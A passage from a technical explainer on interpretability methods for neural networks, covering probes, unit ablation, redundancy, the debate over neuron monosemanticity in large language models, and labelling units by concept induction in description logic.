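A probe can perform well with one neuron even when others also carry the concept. If two neurons carry the same signal, one is enough for the probe, and it may leave out the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend removing the neurons the probe selected and searching again.

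### A second dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of unit 221 in BERT, an early language model. The questions from the website Quora that most activated the unit were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it were about events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one of these sources, used alone, would have led to a clear and apparently well-supported label.

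To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues grouped sentences from four datasets into sets of ten. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one unit | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
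| Random | 29 | 14% |

On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. This seems to be mainly because BERT places similar sentences close together and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. So the sentences furthest along any direction are often similar to each other, but in a different way in each dataset. This also explains why random directions did as well as units. These units were the outputs of BERT's last layer, which have no activation function of their own, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally arbitrary.

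Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some relationships between units and words that held across datasets. They checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation. This was true of 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs in a single dataset but only 1.9% in all four, though chance alone would produce almost none.

A second dataset helps only if it contains inputs that could expose a wrong label. In the data for the compound words, the negative examples were phrases that shared one word with the target, such as "social" followed by something else. Many single neurons distinguished the target from these phrases almost perfectly, and only a much wider collection of text revealed the unrelated phrases that also activated them. Another neuron had an F1-score above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section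 headings, which were too rare in the random negative examples to affect the score.

### Removing the unit

None of these tests shows that the network uses the unit. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set units to zero and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. The correlation was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

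Earlier studies had measured the loss over all classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured each class separately and found large effects that the average hid. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered an AlexNet's accuracy on 365 kinds of places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which is only 0.14 points when averaged over 365 classes. Removing more selective units also tended to have a larger effect on the class most affected. Measuring each class separately helps researchers avoid dismissing a unit because the network does well overall without it, or calling a unit specific when its removal harms every class equally.

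The largest of the 365 drops in class accuracy will usually be above zero even for a unit with no special role, because accuracy measured on only 200 test images per class is noisy. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from a rotated copy of the layer, and found that this affected the most affected classes less than removing units did. Another safeguard is to identify the most affected class on half of the images and measure its drop on the other half.

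In language models, removing one neuron can have a tiny effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed a neuron for French from their smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8%, but removing a comparable neuron from their largest model raised it by only 0.2%. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that in a model with 250,880 MLP neurons, the median effect of a single neuron on the model's written reasoning was below the smallest effect the method could measure. The researchers also ranked neurons by importance on each half of the data, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.059. A zero result in a large model may therefore mean only that the measurement was too coarse.

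The effect of removing neurons is easier to measure for larger groups. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing neurons selected for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Random groups used for comparison should come from the same layers as the selected neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares a set of 2,672 neurons with five random sets that each match its number of neurons in every layer.

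Ablation also requires choosing a value to replace the unit's activation. Setting a wheel unit to zero represents the absence of a wheel. If half of the photographs have wheels, setting the unit to its average gives every photograph, even one of a tree, a value halfway between "wheel" and "no wheel". Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage than zeros. A third option is to use the unit's activation on another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that this method and zero ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so it is safer to try more than one method. Leavitt and Morcos point out that no version of ablation can show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit in the first place.

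### Two units for the same concept

Suppose the classifier has two wheel units, A and B. Each outputs 1 if there is a wheel and 0 if there is none. The next layer combines them as

wheel signal = min(1, A + B)

which it can calculate with a ReLU as A + B − ReLU(A + B − 1). A third unit detects windows. On recorded activations, A could not do better. Its precision, recall and IoU for wheels are all 1, and a probe needs no other unit. Ablation gives these results:

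| Units removed | Wheel signal when there is a wheel | Accuracy on bicycles and buses | Accuracy on houses and trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| A | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| A and B | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Without A and B, the network mistakes bicycles for trees and buses for houses. Removing A alone has no effect, because B is enough to bring the signal to 1. A researcher who removed only A would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

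Removing only an idle copy of the wheel unit, one with no outgoing weights, would also change nothing. To distinguish A from an idle copy, one can find B by excluding A and training the probe again, then remove B. After that, removing A destroys the wheel signal, while removing the idle copy still changes nothing.

Real networks have both redundant and critical neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons involved in following "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them barely changed the model's predictions. But in a group for copying earlier text, removing one neuron raised the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predictions shifted, from 0.05 to 7.37.

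A backup may also become active only after the damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the attention heads that GPT-2 mainly uses to complete a sentence with the right name. The contribution of the backup heads roughly tripled, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

One way to deal with redundancy is to remove the concept's direction from the whole layer. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit that distinguished function words from content words had almost no effect, but removing the corresponding direction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. This test shows that the network uses the concept, but it can't show that the concept is localised in any one unit, because it removes the signal from all units at once.

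### Topographic training, where the tests disagree

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested a penalty that makes neighbouring units similar. They arranged units on a grid and trained image transformers with

total loss = task loss + α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where wᵢ holds the weights of unit i and the sum runs over pairs of neighbours. They applied the penalty to the output weights of the attention layers in all 12 blocks. The networks had to sort images into 100 ImageNet classes, with about 127,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation. Ranka and colleagues trained three networks for each of three values of α.

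The single-unit score measures how unevenly a unit's activation is spread over the classes. It is 1 if only one class activates the unit and 0 if all classes activate it equally. A second test measured causal effects, using 20 classes and the 16 units that each class activated most. It copied these units' activations from an image of that class into the network while the network processed an image of another class, and measured how much the output changed. The patching ratio is this change divided by the change from copying the activations of 16 random units.

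| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Mean single-unit score | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Mean grid distance between the 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |

The single-unit score hardly changed, while the patching ratio rose by two thirds. Ranka and colleagues explain that the single-unit score measures each unit separately and so can't capture how units work together, whereas patching tests a set of units jointly. They think the penalty organised units into clusters that work together without making any unit more selective. This could happen if the penalty makes a unit's neighbour respond to the same classes. The unit's own score would stay the same, but copying both units would change the output more than copying one.

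The rise in the ratio is better evidence that the most active units gained influence relative to random ones than that influence moved into compact regions of the grid. Ranka and colleagues selected the 16 units by activation, not by position. Even at α = 1, these units were only 6% closer together than without the penalty, and random units would be 10.62 apart. At α = 0.1, the selected units were not significantly closer, although the ratio had already risen to 2.27.

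The ratio uses the absolute change in the output, so it doesn't show that the 16 units are enough to make the network choose their class. The reported p < 0.0001 comes from treating 60 combinations of class and network as independent, although there were only three networks per setting. A test on the averages of the three networks gave p = 0.08. All three networks at α = 1 had ratios of at least 2.5, so the direction of the effect is consistent.

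The unchanged single-unit score doesn't rule out cleaner units, either. Like the class selectivity index, it measures only selectivity for classes, and Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss textures and parts. A unit that responded equally to 34 classes and not to the others would get the average score of 0.234, and it could be either a clean detector for a part those classes share or a mixture.

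Ranka and colleagues also report that an SAE needed 11% fewer active features per input at α = 1, which they present as tentative evidence of less superposition. But the averages they report are above 1,100 active features per input, while the SAE they describe keeps only 32, so the 11% figure is hard to use. In a smaller, four-layer network, the patching ratio never exceeded 1.42.

### A short protocol

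For a single unit and a single concept, these tests can be combined as follows:

1. Use one part of the data to choose the unit, the label, the sign of the activation and the threshold. Don't change them afterwards.
2. Measure precision, recall and IoU on new inputs, from the same source and from at least one other. Sample weak activations as well as strong ones, and include near misses, such as plates and round windows for a wheel unit.
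3. Repeat the whole search on a random rotation of the layer, on an untrained network of the same design, and with shuffled labels. The chosen unit should do clearly better on the new inputs than the best match from each of these.
4. Compare a probe that uses only this unit with probes that use many. Then exclude the unit and train the probes again. Some loss of accuracy is a good sign, but related units, such as one for spokes, will usually still allow a partial prediction.
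5. Remove the unit and measure the change in loss separately for held-out inputs with and without the concept. Compare it with the effect of removing equally active units from the same layer, and try at least two replacement values.
6. If little changes, remove the unit together with any substitutes from step 4.

A unit that passes steps 2 and 3 is a good detector, whether or not the network uses it. To conclude that the concept is localised in that unit, a researcher also needs to find a clear, specific effect in step 5 and no good substitute in step 4. If the effect appears only in step 6, the concept belongs to a group of units, and the researcher should name the whole group.

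## Whether networks localise concepts without a penalty

Most penalties on hidden units are useful only if ordinary training leaves concepts mixed. If training already gives most concepts their own units, a designer needs a penalty only to put a particular concept in a particular place. For several years most interpretability researchers assumed that networks mix concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that they mostly don't, and other groups have since tested parts of that claim.

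### Why neurons looked tangled

The neuron for cat faces and car fronts came from an image network, but neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had a person score neurons from a one-layer model for interpretability, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron described in the paper's announcement was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

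In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. This matches the GPT-2 result described earlier.

These numbers are very low, but they depend heavily on the test. The figure was 35% for the ordinary models in Anthropic's 2022 test of softmax linear units, where evaluators only had to find a hypothesis for strong activations, not predict their strength. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference between 1.7% in 2023 and Cammarata's 90% in 2026 comes from better models, better tools or an easier test. Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 would separate these effects.

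### A retrained image network

Cammarata's most controlled evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied most. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this was because there were too few neurons.

Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. They did not mix more unrelated concepts, which we would expect if a lack of room caused the mixing.

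This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that InceptionV1 mixed concepts because it was too small. It doesn't show that concepts line up cleanly with neurons in every image network, and Cammarata found that the original architecture still produced messy deep layers when retrained. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, which is even older, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. These findings can all be right if architecture determines how cleanly concepts line up with neurons. Anyone working with an older network would then still have to check how well its neurons match concepts.

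Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that gave superposition its name. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car concept in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen, but it is unclear how often trained networks meet the conditions for it.

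### What most neurons do in large language models

For language models, Cammarata relies on what the essay calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits treated the positive and negative poles of each neuron separately and gave these estimates:

| What the pole responds to | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
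| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but warns against treating the 90% as precise. When Cammarata looked only at strong activations in smaller samples, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker condition than having one job, since a pole with two related jobs also meets it.

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. They call a group of activations with the same function a "mode", and found that most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. Some neurons had more than one mode. For example, a Colorado neuron also has a rare "Tornado" mode.

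They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token (a token is a word or word-piece). Where activations were high, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that any simulation could have repaired.
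- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. If only one passage in 100 makes a neuron fire and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, only 16% of its picks are right, because passages that don't make the neuron fire are so much more common. The unit with a selectivity index of 0.89 had a precision of only 0.15 for the same reason. The simulation is a harder test, because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token and measures whether the errors matter to the model. A score of 73% is good for a short description, but it leaves over a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained even where the neuron is easiest to describe.

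### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also measured how much of the neurons' activity the model needs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small MLPs, or experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

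The effect of a 2.9% rise in loss depends on the original loss. If the loss was 2, it rises to 2.058, and the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token falls by about 6%. This is a small drop, given that more than nine tenths of the activations were removed.

However, a layer can be sparse even when all its neurons are polysemantic. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each of which responds to five unrelated concepts, and a typical input contains two of the 500 concepts. Only two neurons fire, and removing the other 98 doesn't change the output. Rare concepts also led the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to overlap their features. Sparsity makes neurons easier to study because fewer of them matter at once, but it can't show that each neuron responds to only one concept.

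The finding also came from one model. In a replication, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts. The replication fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four dense families, the share of neurons fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold:

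| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The test is slightly stricter for large models because their loss is usually lower, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. This seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase. Large models may also have more specialised neurons. If many neurons for particular cars replace one car neuron, more neurons may fire on a sentence about a taxi, and each may be cleaner than the one it replaced. The rising count is therefore weak evidence that neurons are polysemantic. But it strongly suggests that nobody will explain all of a large model's prediction by reading a list of neurons, because the list would have hundreds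 of thousands of entries even with perfect labels.

The 92.2% figure also excludes part of the model. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included, instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%. This is still sparse, and sparser than the largest Gemma 3.

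### Circuits for narrow tasks

A person who wants to know why a model wrote "are" instead of "is" doesn't need an account of everything the model computed. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind choices of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured m, how much more the model favours the correct verb form over the other one. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on m, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

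faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. A second score, completeness, has the same formula but starts with m after removing the circuit and keeping everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the network had good substitutes for the circuit, completeness would stay well above 0, so this score also guards against the redundancy problem that affects the ablation of single units.

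About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both. A neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts as two, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. Circuits made of SAE features were no sparser.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices. First, researchers had usually represented the neurons by the MLP's output, which mixes all the neurons' activations together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the earlier argument about activation functions, which act on the activations and not on the mixed output. Second, researchers had usually estimated each neuron's effect with integrated gradients, which averages over many intermediate inputs and is noisy in deep models. Switching to RelP, which needs a single backward pass through a simplified copy of the model, closed the remaining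 gap between neurons and SAEs.

These results are compatible with the figure of 286,000 neurons for Gemma 3, because that is how many the model needs to keep its predictions almost intact on ordinary text, while 200 neurons are enough to preserve one preference in simple sentences. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons with recognisable roles in a task with several steps, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing these groups changed the answer. This is better evidence than the sparsity figures that neurons are useful units for explaining particular behaviours, though it doesn't establish that the same neurons have no other roles.

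### The router's share of the credit

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look more selective than they are. Suppose a router sends only French text to one expert, and a neuron in that expert fires on every verb. The neuron will seem to detect French verbs specifically, even though the router is what selects for French.

In the replication, the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on unusually few different tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. For two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. The neurons then looked almost as selective, which suggests that sorting the tokens accounts for much of the effect. This result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was not one of the two models and whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

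In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used probes limited to a few neurons and found expert neurons consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. Across the twelve models they studied, neurons were less polysemantic when the model used fewer experts at once. The router's sorting may partly explain this. Cammarata, by contrast, found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, but a test that 90% of neurons pass may be too lenient to detect the difference.

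The router's selection of tokens is not a problem for someone who uses a neuron's label while the model is running, because the neuron only receives the tokens that the router sends it. The selection does matter when comparing architectures, so a fair comparison would sort a dense model's tokens into equally narrow groups before scoring its neurons.

### Strong and weak activations

Both sides agree that strong activations matter most. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are also most precise in those ranges. The replication found that every family of models could do without most of its weaker activations.

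Researchers disagree about what a neuron's weaker activations contain. In Cammarata's experience, examining them shows that the neuron also responds to related things, but seldom makes it unintelligible. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. But "Softmax Linear Units" showed that neurons can seem easy to interpret at high activations while the network still passes on many features through low ones.

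The threshold can change the result even if everyone agrees on what the neuron does. Suppose the Titanic neuron fires at 10 on text about the ship, which makes up 0.1% of all tokens, and at 4 on text about other voyages, which makes up 1%. With a threshold at half the maximum activation, only text about the Titanic counts. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, the top 1% of tokens count, and nine tenths of those are about other voyages, so the same neuron would be classed as mostly a voyage neuron. Cammarata notes that percentiles are more common, but is reluctant to impose any one standard on all neurons.

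An average rise in loss of 2.9% doesn't show what the weak activations do, because the loss could have risen much more on a few kinds of text. Average accuracy similarly hid the effect of removing the waterfall unit. Researchers would learn more by removing the weak activations and reporting the change in loss separately for code, arithmetic, rare languages and other kinds of text. They would also need to test each description across the full range of activations, with raters who don't know how strongly the neuron fired.

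### What a neuron detects and what it adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have only one effect. Every MLP neuron in a transformer influences the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total that all layers read from and add to. Shone and Dunlap therefore used a tool called the J-lens to examine what these output vectors mean.

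Suppose a language model had a neuron for both cats and car fronts, and the computation in later layers depended on which one was present. The neuron's output vector would have to contain a cat part and a car part, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one each time. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron does not count as such a case, because it adds the same name in both of its contexts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a label for it is not specific to one layer.

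This is the most direct evidence against superposition in language model neurons, because superposition would require mixed output vectors. It is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Someone who sees the "John" neuron fire learns what the model is now more likely to write, but can't tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. The 1% therefore doesn't measure how well a neuron identifies its input.

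Some researchers at Anthropic still hold the older view that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, in a way that depends on context. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from this premise in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. To decide between it and the 1% figure, one could remove a neuron on each kind of input that activates it and record which later neurons change. If removing the "John" neuron has the same effects in passages about passwords and passages about the Bible, the neuron has one role in both. If the effects differ, a single label for its output is too simple. Tigges and colleagues grouped cases by their connections in much this way, in a different model, and usually found one dominant mode.

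Turner and colleagues also point out that even someone who knew what every neuron does could misread how the neurons work together. Components communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are components, so two components can have a large weight between them even though they are never active together. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model.

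The papers' claims conflict less than their titles suggest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts. It found fewer parts in the MLPs than there were neurons, but one would expect it to find more parts than neurons if the MLPs packed in more computations than they had neurons. So a network can have superposition in the residual stream, where its layers exchange information, even if most of its neurons are monosemantic.

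Neurons are useful even without a settled theory. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and by what they add, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that a single neuron often either misses part of a concept or responds to something slightly different. Steering the model's behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models.

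### One job or a few

Researchers disagree about how many neurons are arbitrary mixtures of concepts, and about why concepts share a neuron when they do. Tigges and colleagues write only that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, and neither they nor Cammarata claim that every neuron has exactly one. Their critics don't claim that all neurons are arbitrary mixtures.

According to Cammarata, most remaining cases are chains of related concepts, like the "diy" neuron. Superposition predicts instead that if a network puts concepts together only because they don't interfere, the concepts that share a neuron should be no more alike than concepts from different neurons. To test this, a researcher could take pairs of concepts that share a neuron, mix in false pairs made of concepts from different neurons, and ask raters how closely the concepts in each pair are related,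 without telling them which pairs are real. The false pairs are essential because people can find a connection between almost any two things.

Another test is to follow neurons during training. Cammarata did this with the least legible neurons in the retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and saw their responses spread to neighbouring concepts. A random sample of neurons would show how common this is, and whether some pick up an unrelated concept without an intermediate step.

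The 90% figure needs an independent check, with a definition of "one job" fixed before the raters see the neurons. A labelling study that inneratom-ai has announced is meant to test the figure. Until someone completes such a check, the figure is best read as an experienced researcher's estimate. The evidence from Tigges and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but Cammarata is one of their co-authors, so the findings of Arora's group and of Shone and Dunlap are more valuable as independent support.

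### Unusual text

All of these results also depend on the text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is meant to explain and predict behaviour in new situations, so success on familiar text is weak evidence that a method will work where it is needed. The post recommends testing on several kinds of input, including gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that make models behave strangely and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

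Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT results, in which one unit seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset, show that this risk is real. Tigges and colleagues partly address it with newly written passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in their corpus. These passages show that a description holds for new text of the kind it describes, but they can't rule out that the neuron also responds to another kind of text that nobody thought to try. Testing for this would require fixing the descriptions in advance, running the model on jailbreaks and gibberish, and counting the strong activations the descriptions fail to predict.

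### What a penalty could still add

If Cammarata is right about modern language models, a general penalty that encourages monosemanticity would improve them little. It would then be hard to justify losing accuracy, as image classifiers did when Leavitt and Morcos forced their units to be more selective. The InceptionV1 result suggests trying a better architecture first, since that made nearly every neuron in the last layer readable without any term in the loss that rewarded readability.

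Monosemantic neurons represent the concepts that were useful in training, at the level of detail that the network's size allows. A small network may have a neuron for cars and none for taxis. A designer who needs a taxi unit can train a larger network and hope that one appears, or use labels to assign the concept to a unit. Ordinary training also doesn't limit a concept to one place. The facts that Shone and Dunlap studied were spread over many neurons, even though those neurons were readable. Penalties that anchor a concept, or that reduce the number of units a computation needs, are therefore useful even when every neuron is monosemantic.

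## Explaining a unit by what separates activating from non-activating inputs

Even when a unit represents one clear concept, we still have to identify that concept. A useful label describes something that the photographs that activate the unit have and the others lack. Looking for what the most strongly activating photographs share isn't enough, because they usually share many things. Ten photographs of buses, for example, will nearly all contain a road, some sky and a few buildings, but so will many photographs that don't activate the unit.

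Concept Induction searches for a description in formal logic that separates activating from non-activating inputs. The method comes from research on the Semantic Web, a project to publish data in a form that computers can reason about, where people use it to write class definitions from examples. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to label hidden units. A person can check why a label fits a photograph by following the steps of the inference, which is impossible when another neural network supplies the label.

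### The problem in logical form

The search takes three inputs:

- P, the positive examples, which are inputs that activate the unit.
- N, the negative examples, which are inputs that do not.
- K, the background knowledge, which is a list of statements about the examples ("photograph 1 contains a bus") and about classes ("every bus is a vehicle").

It looks for an expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

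⊨ means "entails", and ⊭ means "does not entail". K entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever everything in K is true. From the two statements above, K entails that photograph 1 contains a vehicle, even though K does not include that statement explicitly.

E belongs to a description logic, a formal language for describing classes of things. *Logical Separability of Incomplete Data under Ontologies* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) defines one such language, ALCI, from class names, relations and three operations: "not", "and", and "has this relation to something that is". The paper derives "or" from "not" and "and", since a thing is a bus or a tram exactly when it is not both a non-bus and a non-tram.

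| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ⊓ Red | is a vehicle and is red |
| Bus ⊔ Tram | is a bus or a tram |
| ¬Bus | is not a bus |
| ∃hasPart.Wheel | has a part that is a wheel |
| ∃contains.(Vehicle ⊓ ∃hasPart.Wheel) | contains a vehicle that has a part that is a wheel |

Brackets change what an expression means. ∃contains.Table ⊓ ∃contains.Bed describes a photograph with a table and a bed, whereas ∃contains.(Table ⊓ Bed) describes a photograph with a single object that is both. An early study, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), got an expression of the second kind but read it as a table and a bed, which is surely the more sensible label but not what the formula means.

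### Why "not entailed" differs from "false"

Suppose the annotation of a photograph lists only a sofa and a lamp. K does not entail that the photograph contains a bicycle, but it does not entail that there is no bicycle either, because the annotator may have overlooked one. Under this open-world reading, a missing statement is unknown rather than false.

Jung and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of excluding a negative example. In weak separation, K does not entail that E fits the example. In strong separation, K entails that E does not fit it. The definition above requires only weak separation, so the photograph with the sofa can be a negative example for "contains a bicycle" even though nobody has ruled out a bicycle.

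Classical databases use a closed-world reading, which treats anything unrecorded as false, and the two kinds of separation are then the same. The choice of reading matters most for labels with "not" in them. On the open-world reading, no photograph counts as "contains no people" unless K includes something that rules people out, and annotations rarely do. The closed-world reading makes such labels available, but it treats anything missing from the annotations as absent from the photograph. Dalal and colleagues found the annotations in ADE20K, a large collection of annotated photographs, too incomplete to check labels against, so they paid people to add to the annotations of 1,050 photographs.

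Often no expression separates P from N perfectly. The search then returns the expressions with the best coverage:

coverage(E) = (positives for which K entails E + negatives for which it does not) / (all positives and negatives)

Coverage is ordinary classification accuracy, so it is not very informative when N is much larger than P. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that fits no photograph has a coverage of 0.99.

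### A worked example with six photographs

A unit fires on three photographs and stays silent on three others:

| Photograph | Annotated objects | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bus, road | fires |
| 2 | bicycle, road, tree | fires |
| 3 | tram, road | fires |
| 4 | house, tree | silent |
| 5 | road, tree | silent |
| 6 | sofa, lamp | silent |

The background knowledge has a hierarchy with two levels. Bus, bicycle and tram are kinds of vehicle, and sofa and lamp are kinds of furniture. Consider three candidate expressions:

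| Candidate | Positives it fits | Negatives it fits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a bus | 1 | none | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Contains a vehicle | 1, 2, 3 | none | 6/6 = 1 |
| Contains a vehicle and contains a road | 1, 2, 3 | none | 6/6 = 1 |

Two candidates perfectly separate activating from non-activating inputs, and the usual tie-breaker is to choose the shorter one, "contains a vehicle". No annotation mentions a vehicle, so this candidate would match no inputs without the hierarchy.

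Now an annotator notices a bicycle behind the sofa in photograph 6. The photograph and the unit's activation haven't changed, but K now entails that a negative example contains a vehicle. The coverage of "contains a vehicle" drops to 5/6, or 0.83, while "contains a bus" stays at 0.67. "Contains a vehicle and contains a road" becomes the answer because the living room has no road, so its coverage is still 1.

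The unit may have been responding only to vehicles on roads. The original six annotations fitted "vehicles" and "vehicles on roads" equally well, and only a negative example showing a vehicle without a road could distinguish the two. Negative examples are therefore most useful when they resemble the positive ones, since even a thousand photographs of forests would not have ruled out "vehicles".

### DL-Learner and ECII

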